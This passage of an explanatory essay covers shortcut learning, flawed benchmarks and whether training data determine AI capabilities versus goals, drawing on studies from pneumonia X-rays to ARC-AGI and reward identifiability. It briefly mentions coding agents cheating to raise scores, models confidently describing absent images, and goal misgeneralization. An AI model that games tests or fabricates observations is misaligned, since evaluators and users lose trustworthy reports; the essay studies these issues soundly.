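Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals,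 but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH ones (1.2 per cent), so a network could do well just by recognizing the hospital. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai and $q$ the share of X-rays without pneumonia that did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and treats X-rays from the same hospital as ties, has

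$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

In the full dataset, $p$ is about 0.915 and $q$ is about 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set, although the rule ignores the patient's lungs.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95 per cent of the NIH test X-rays and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients, which appear in a corner of the picture, but most other regions also indicated the hospital. This shows only that the cue was available. The pneumonia network's AUC fell to 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and this is better evidence that it used the cue.

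Zech and colleagues then varied the cue directly by drawing five training sets, changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH (per cent) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
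| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the in-distribution test. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on data from either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the data may therefore have improved the network somewhat while greatly inflating its in-distribution score.

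Testing at the original hospitals could not expose this problem, because the link between hospital and pneumonia held there too. The data favoured the wrong rule, as it did with the surgical ink.

Testing at a new hospital exposes only the cues that differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs could detect the tubes instead, score well at every hospital, and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients, so a network could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

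A model can score lower at a new site for reasons other than a shortcut. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports that four standard networks did worse on children's X-rays from a hospital in Hainan than on a public dataset from Guangzhou. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by up to 0.19. But the Hainan hospital also used evidence about the pathogen to classify each case, so the two datasets may differ in what their labels mean as well as in their images.

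### Questions about pictures that nobody supplied

Newer medical systems often combine a language model with a component that processes images. These multimodal models can answer written questions about an X-ray. The question itself may reveal the answer, which gives the models another possible shortcut.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this with ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from four US health systems. They trained a small text-only language model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, on the public questions and answers without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had presumably learned regularities in the wording of the questions and answer options, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers did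 for SNLI and MNLI.

That result proves that a text-based rule can pass the test, but not that multimodal models use one. Asadi and colleagues therefore gave four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) questions from six benchmarks with the pictures or videos removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy. The paper gives enough detail to compare percentage accuracy without and with pictures for three benchmarks and three of the models.

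| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48, then 76 | 50, then 68 | 45, then 81 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44, then 66 | 49, then 66 | 38, then 78 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44, then 62 | 45, then 64 | 32, then 69 |

The newer Gemini model gained much more from the pictures than the older one. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 per cent without pictures and 37 points more with them. This conflicts with the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without pictures exceeded the accuracy that pictures added. The counts behind the table come from a later stage of the study, so the settings may have differed.

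The 70 to 80 per cent figure is also not corrected for guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 70 per cent on it with the pictures and guessed at random without them, it would score about 50 per cent, which is 71 per cent of its original accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its picture. This left about a quarter of each of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. The procedure keeps questions on which a model's best guess from the text is wrong, so the text of the remaining questions is likely to mislead models, as in the half of HANS on which the heuristics fail, and not just leave them dependent on the pictures.

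A model can also use legitimate knowledge to answer correctly without the picture. On *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, commercial models averaged 51.5 per cent without the visual evidence, compared with 25.9 per cent for chance, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 64.0 per cent. *VMMU* attributes these scores to the models eliminating implausible options and using what they knew about the subject, as students do.

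*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) offers a way to separate the two explanations. It trains a model on the text of some test questions and checks whether the model gets better at answering the others. On two template-based benchmarks, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, this training raised Qwen2-7B's scores without pictures by 17.9 and 13.1 percentage points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn. On MMMU, an earlier version of MMMU-Pro, training helped little, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without pictures, probably mostly from knowledge it already had.

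Models also often describe pictures they have not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked questions such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching an X-ray. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average, and some newer versions did so more often than older ones. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model had been using hidden patterns in the questions that it did not use when deliberately guessing, though they did not trace the mechanism inside it.

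More recent open models still show some of these weaknesses. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on questions with the pictures removed. It found that many of the scores that held up without the pictures came from models repeating one answer that matched a common label. It also found that the position of the answers in multiple-choice questions gave models cues. Benchmarks still allow such shortcuts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests of whether a model notices that a question about a picture has no valid answer. In one of these tests, a probe given only the question text perfectly separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones.

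### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can also rely on the form of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this using facts such as which country a city is in or who wrote a book. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech) and kept the wording vague so it would not reveal the subject. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data, on about 21,600 examples.

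A model could complete these sentences by using the names or by relying partly on the pattern. To separate the two, Shaib and colleagues put the same names into a pattern that belonged to another subject. They also kept the original pattern but replaced important words with opposites or random words. The table shows the percentage of facts that the instruction-tuned models completed as they had in training.

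| Test sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern and wording | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Pattern from another subject | 42 | 51 | 40 |
| Original pattern, opposite meaning | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Original pattern, random words | 24 | 22 | 13 |

OLMo-2 had been trained on 3 trillion tokens of text, but a comparatively tiny set of further examples made its answers depend heavily on sentence patterns. The largest model depended on them at least as much as the smallest. It handled paraphrases of the original sentences better, but lost much of this advantage when the paraphrase came from another subject. Scores with random words were low, so the pattern alone was seldom enough to produce the expected answer. Shaib and colleagues' most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore unusual.

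The pattern and the subject always appeared together in this experiment, so the results do not show how often models learn such a shortcut from ordinary training data.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in models they had not fine-tuned. On one task, judging whether a message was positive or negative, they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B was right 85 per cent of the time with "in-domain" patterns and 48 per cent with the others. Accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent for GPT-4o and from 100 to 44 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent with both kinds of pattern.

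These gaps show that the models were sensitive to wording, but they only weakly support the explanation that the models had linked patterns to subjects. The researchers counted a pattern as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and the rest as out of domain. A synonym of a prompt that worked is likely to work better than a synonym of one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they do not know whether those models were trained on the relevant examples. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the study does not show whether the newest systems have this weakness.

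*Chimera* (2025) tested 15 multimodal models for reliance on superficial language patterns and found that the larger ones were slightly less susceptible. Greater size and broader training evidently help with some shortcuts, as pretraining helped BERT and RoBERTa on HANS, but the improvement is uneven.

### Failures that newer models overcame

The strongest evidence that such weaknesses can disappear comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Each puzzle follows a different logic, so the solver cannot learn its rule in advance. At least two people solved each puzzle without special training.

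A few pairs of grids never rule out every unintended transformation. For example, if every blue square in the examples is also the largest shape, "move the blue shape" and "move the largest shape" both fit. The solver has to prefer the rule the puzzle's human author intended, so these puzzles test fairly directly whether a model's inductive bias resembles people's.

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent at its medium setting, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score below 5 per cent as little more than noise. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent, or 54 per cent with an added program that repeatedly checked and revised its solutions. According to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November. The improvement in the 14 months to July 2026 shows that o3's score was not a lasting limit of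 learning from examples.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. They also sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked, and then could not build on that success in later levels. This second failure resembles a shortcut, since the model gets the right result without learning the rule behind it.

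These failures declined even faster. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent in July 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent. But part of the rise came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and stores information for it to use later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

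OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with no change to its weights. The two settings kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long. Some of the low scores therefore came from poor memory, and the model already had more of the necessary skill than those scores indicated.

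It is harder to say how general the new skill is. Chollet and colleagues, writing before the 2026 scores, argued that models reason well mainly in areas their training data cover, and warned that this had created new forms of contamination, even when models have not memorized the answers. The winning entry in their 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. The puzzles behind the published scores are also "semi-private", since testing commercial models means sending the puzzles to the companies that run them.

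Even if practice on similar puzzles explains the progress, it still shows that suitable data can teach models to pick the rule people intend, at least for that kind of puzzle. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, which has quite a different format, makes a very narrow explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because developers can generate practice games too.

### Coding scores that mislead in both directions

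A high score is weaker evidence of a skill when the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description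 omitted.

Flaws like these lower the scores of models that solve the stated problem. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If models could solve none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the best score at the time. This bound is rough because some of the 82 may be very difficult rather than impossible, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

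Leaked solutions have the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so they had seen those problems in training. The audit does not show how much of any model's score came from memory, because a model that can recite a solution when prompted may not have used it during the test.

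The two faults interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this setting around a particular release. A capable programmer who knew only the description would probably have failed, while a model that remembered the project's history could pass. Such a problem does distinguish between two rules, but it rewards the wrong one. (Agents can also raise their scores by cheating, which raises questions about their goals as well as their skills.)

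Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" in a separate review, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less evidence of leaks. The best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it as well.

### Why the causes stay hidden

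Repeated, sound testing can show whether a shortcut persists in new models, but it seldom reveals the cause. Zech and colleagues could change the pneumonia rate in each hospital's data and keep the rest of training the same. Nobody outside the companies can do this with GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Pro, because developers have mostly not disclosed what their models trained on. OpenAI looked for leaks in its competitors' models by prompting them.

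At least three explanations could account for the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. Developers may have added training examples that ruled out the wrong transformations, in which case better data produced the skill. Larger models or different training methods may have changed the inductive bias, so that the same data led to better rules. Or the models may already have had much of the skill and needed more working time to apply it. Scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for how far training data determine capabilities.

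Chollet and colleagues argue that current methods can reliably automate a task if the training data cover enough of the relevant knowledge and a program can check the results. ARC puzzles fit this description, since each has a single correct grid. The rapid progress on them supports Soares and Yudkowsky's premise that training corrects errors of competence, as long as training can detect them. Training did not correct the pneumonia network's errors because relying on which hospital an image came from made its predictions more accurate at the two hospitals that supplied its training data.

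## What theory says data can and cannot determine

Suppose an object can be round or not, red or not, and on the left or not, which makes eight possible combinations. In training, the three features always occur together, so a learner sees only objects with all three, labelled "yes", and objects with none, labelled "no". A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight combinations, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The training labels fix the answers for these two combinations and leave the other six open, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the data perfectly.

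For any combination the learner has not seen, 32 of the 64 rules output "yes" and 32 output "no". Each correct label for a new combination eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a single rule remains only after all six missing combinations are labeled. With ten features that always agree, $2^{1022}$ rules fit the data.

The calculation is the same whether "yes" means "this is a coin", which makes the 64 rules versions of a skill, or "collect this", which makes them versions of a goal. Inductive bias makes some rules more likely to be learned than others, so the count is not a probability. Alignment researchers dispute how much can be concluded from such counts.

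A label can be more informative if the learner considers only some of the rules. Suppose it assumes that adding a feature never changes a "yes" to a "no". Only 18 of the 64 rules satisfy this. If a round object with neither of the other features is a "yes", then a round red object and a round object on the left must be too, so one label settles three combinations and leaves five rules. If the answer is "no", 13 rules remain. Soares's premise that many tasks teach the same general lessons requires some structure like this, where one answer constrains others. But the structure here came from an assumption, not from the data, and the same assumption would reduce the number of possible goals by exactly as much.

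The classic philosophical examples of underdetermination concern beliefs and skills, not goals. Nelson Goodman's example is about prediction. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke's example is about arithmetic. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person's answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so 68 quus 57 is 5 instead of 125. Kripke asked what could make it true that the person had meant "plus" all along.

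### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning also offers mathematical results about goals. Its aim is to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards for which an agent's observed behaviour would be the best possible. This large set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives, but the behaviour itself does not support this rule of thumb.

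A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had found a simple way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows that one can assign an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$ of the world. One then adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait.

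For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot can leave a building through a left room or a right room. The potentials are 10 at the start, 0 in the left room, 20 in the right room and 0 outside.

| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to left room | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Start to right room | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Left room to outside | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right room to outside | 0 | −20 | −20 |

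Under the original reward, the left route is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the right route 5. Under the new one, they are worth $-10 + 9 = -1$ and $13 - 18 = -5$. Both values fall by 10, the potential of the starting point, so the left route is still better by 4. The potentials of the rooms cancel because the robot gains a room's potential on entering and loses it on leaving.

The new rewards seem to strongly favour entering the right room and strongly discourage leaving it, but the robot's best behaviour is the same as before, and would be however the rooms were connected. A developer who cares only about what an optimal robot does can therefore ignore the difference between the two rewards. In the terms used earlier, the behaviour can identify the goal up to differences that do not matter.

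Other ambiguities do matter, such as the one between touching the coin and reaching the wall in CoinRun. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which rewards remain possible given various kinds of evidence, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action. It shows that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data, and that how much this matters depends on what the developer wants to use the reward for.

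An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. If the left route is better, an optimal robot always takes it, whether the difference is 4 points or 400. But if a robot chooses partly at random, and takes the worse route less often when the difference is larger, we can infer the size of the difference from how often it takes each route. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) resolves much of the ambiguity with a related assumption, entropy regularization, which gives an agent a reason to keep its actions somewhat random.

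### Bad planning or strange preferences

Random mistakes of a known kind are easy to allow for. People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer may not know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who has to infer both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. They represent the person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, preferences as a reward $R$, and planning ability as a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward into a policy:

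$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward can explain any policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. There are also more interesting explanations. Suppose a driver takes the shortest route home every evening.

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| To get home quickly | Competently |
| To get home as late as possible | By always choosing the worst action for this purpose |
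| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To make exactly these turns | By doing whatever is immediately rewarding |

Watching the driver in other cities may not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the driver does there. Armstrong and Mindermann find the ambiguity even when they assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so a lack of behavioural data does not cause it.

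When too many explanations fit the data, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue in three steps that preferring the simplest explanation fails.

1. Any planner and reward that explain the policy can be turned into the policy by a short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
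2. A short program can turn the policy into a useless explanation, such as "wants nothing and does this anyway".
3. The useless explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite. Let $-p$ be a planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative. If $p$ and $R$ explain the policy, so do $-p$ and $-R$, which take only two more minus signs to describe.

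The correct explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complex than the useless ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for this. It would have to separate preferences from biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price reflected a real preference. Complexity here means program length, which depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such contrived languages, but nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable one.

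People nonetheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these "normative assumptions" from observing behaviour alone. They hope that, given a few such assumptions, the rest could be learned from data.

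This result leaves planning ability as undetermined as goals, although it is sometimes taken to show that goals are especially hard to determine. In the table, the driver who wants to be early and plans well takes the same route as the driver who wants to be late and plans as badly as possible.

### What an agent must know to do well

Some theorems seem to show that capabilities are far more determined. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision without influencing the relevant parts of the environment, as when a classifier labels a picture. It makes these main assumptions:

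- The agent's utility function, which scores the results of its decisions, is known.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is always best.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed, and the agent then decides well without further training.
- It does so for a very large set of changes, which includes forcing any variable in the environment to any value and choosing at random between such changes.

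Under these assumptions, an observer can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the utility from the agent's decisions alone, except in a negligible set of finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a robot might decide each night whether to cover the plants in a greenhouse. Covering them is worth 0. Leaving them uncovered is worth 1 if there is no frost and −1 if there is. An experimenter wants to learn $f$, the probability of frost when someone opens the vent.

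1. The experimenter tells the robot that someone will open the vent. The robot covers the plants, so $f$ must be more than one half.
2. The experimenter says that a heater will prevent frost, and the robot leaves the plants uncovered.
3. The experimenter says that someone will open the vent with probability $q$, and that otherwise the heater will prevent frost. Leaving the plants uncovered is now worth

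$$q(1-2f) + (1-q) = 1 - 2qf$$

4. This is zero when $q = 1/(2f)$, so a perfect robot switches there. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $f = 0.8$.

A similar test with the vent closed might give a probability of 0.25. The experimenter would then know that the vent influences frost, although the robot never stated any probability. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of inference, working backwards from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes.

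In the greenhouse, the robot's decision has no effect on the weather or the vent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities that link actions to results never change. The agent is given a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps. Its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

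If $P$ is the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) and an event with a probability of one half, goals of 51 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps reduce that limit to 0.01. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, goals of 51 steps allow an error of about 0.02, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

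This proof also uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with a probability of 0.7. The agent's goal is to press the button ten times and have the lamp light either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its actions reveal which result it is trying for. If $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so the agent should choose that. If $r$ is 7, "at most 7" is the better option, with a 62 per cent chance. A switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the probability is close to 0.7, and longer sequences of presses give a more precise estimate.

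Agents that pursue only immediate results need not know any of this. An agent that wants the lamp lit at once only needs to know which button lights it more often. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of such probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

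A "world model" in this theorem is only a set of probabilities for what follows each action. An agent could have one without understanding why the probabilities are what they are, much as the transformer trained on orbits predicted planets' positions without learning Newton's law. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain this information, but they don't prove that the agent uses it to plan. They also show that an agent could pursue every goal in one environment perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It would need to know this to cope with changes to the environment. Their theorem does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses that case.

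### Whether the theorems show an asymmetry

These results start from different information, so together they don't show that behaviour leaves goals open but fixes knowledge of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a description of its world, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the description of the world from the behaviour and the goal.

Inferring an agent's goal and inferring its world model require similar conditions. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, researchers can infer an agent's goal, apart from harmless differences, if it acts optimally and they can observe it in enough different environments. They can infer its world model if it acts nearly optimally for enough different goals. Both inferences fail without an assumption of competence, because a robot that presses buttons at random reveals neither its goal nor its world model.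 Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's driver could have any goal, and in the 2025 theorem the permitted error grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.

The theorems support part of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, in that they are consistent with agents sharing a common competence while having different objectives. Two agents that are both very good at many long tasks in the same world must have similar world models, whatever their architecture or training. Both papers also point out that an accurate model can serve any objective in that world. In the 2025 theorem, the agent receives its goal from outside, so its competence doesn't limit which goal it might pursue if nobody supplied one.

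But the theorems show only what an agent must know if it already does well across a wide range of tasks or changes, not that training will produce an agent that does well. Similarly, an agent that competently does what its designers intended in every situation must have the intended goal, or one that leads to the same behaviour, but this is no reason to expect training to produce such an agent.

The world-model theorems are less trivial than that statement because they show that success at a limited set of tasks implies general knowledge. In the lamp example, a series of either-or choices reveals a probability that the agent could use for different purposes. A comparable theorem about goals would have to show that an agent's choices in a limited set of situations determine what it will pursue in all others. Results on inverse reinforcement learning come closest, but they depend on an assumption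 about how rationally the agent acts.

Even so, the world-model theorems cover a broad set of tasks. The proof of the 2025 theorem requires about $n$ either-or choices to estimate each probability, so the agent has to do well at tasks that involve every part of its world. The theorems also assume that the probabilities never change, which rules out worlds like Goodman's, in which emeralds turn out to be a different color after a certain date. These conditions are very different from those of an agent that has seen only two of the eight combinations of features in the first example.

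Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify the model, and so cannot cope with changes that require one. Suppose the greenhouse robot has learned only from records of ordinary nights, which show that frost and an open vent usually occur together. The records fit equally well whether open vents let in the frost or frost comes first and ice jams the vent open. The robot needs to know which is true to decide whether to cover the plants when someone opens the vent on purpose, but without further assumptions it cannot find out from any number of similar records. The theorem that links robust competence to a correct causal model explains why the data leave this skill undetermined.

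## Whether capabilities and goals can be told apart

The theorems on world models represent an agent's goal with a utility function and its knowledge with probabilities, so the two are separate by construction. A trained network's weights have no such division, and people describe its behaviour sometimes in terms of skills and sometimes in terms of aims. Whether a shortcut is evidence about capabilities or about goals therefore depends on how one defines them, and researchers have done so in several ways.

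### What counts as a capability

The simplest definition of capability considers only success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a model as capable of a task if its probability of solving the task within a computational budget reaches a threshold $\delta$, which separates reliable skill from lucky guesses. By this standard, a network that labels a cat repainted with elephant skin as an elephant can't recognize shapes in such pictures, even if a probe could find shape information inside the network.

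Shah and colleagues use a more generous definition of capability. A model is capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean writing a better prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, on the new inputs, the model be capable of the intended task but its untuned behaviour fit a different task instead.

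They illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which explain her choices in its two training examples equally well.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
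|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank her choice first. But if the assistant later has to choose between a cheap non-stop flight by day and an expensive one by night, it will book the expensive one.

Shah and colleagues assume that changing the three weights counts as quick tuning. The assistant is then capable of finding both the flight Alice wants and the most expensive one. It isn't capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. In this example, the features determine the capabilities, while the weights determine the goal. The last layer of an image classifier is also a weighted sum of features, so retraining that layer would count as changing the network's goal.

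For most networks, nobody knows how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call this "a thorny question" and their definition provisional. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few remain. As the agent became better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. They describe the agent at its first peak as having the wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible. But if that agent needed about as long to learn to conserve trees as an untrained one would, the failure would be one of capability under their definition.

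Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea in philosophy that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Their running example is whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have this ability even if he makes mistakes in a dim room. He could also get every vase right without having it, if the forgeries happened to be the vases in the worst condition and he was sorting by condition.

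On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They say a model is trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task, without claiming that models have intentions. An evaluator can test for trying by changing the input. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer if 24 replaces 23, but not if "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question fails the first check, even though 57 is the correct answer to the original question.

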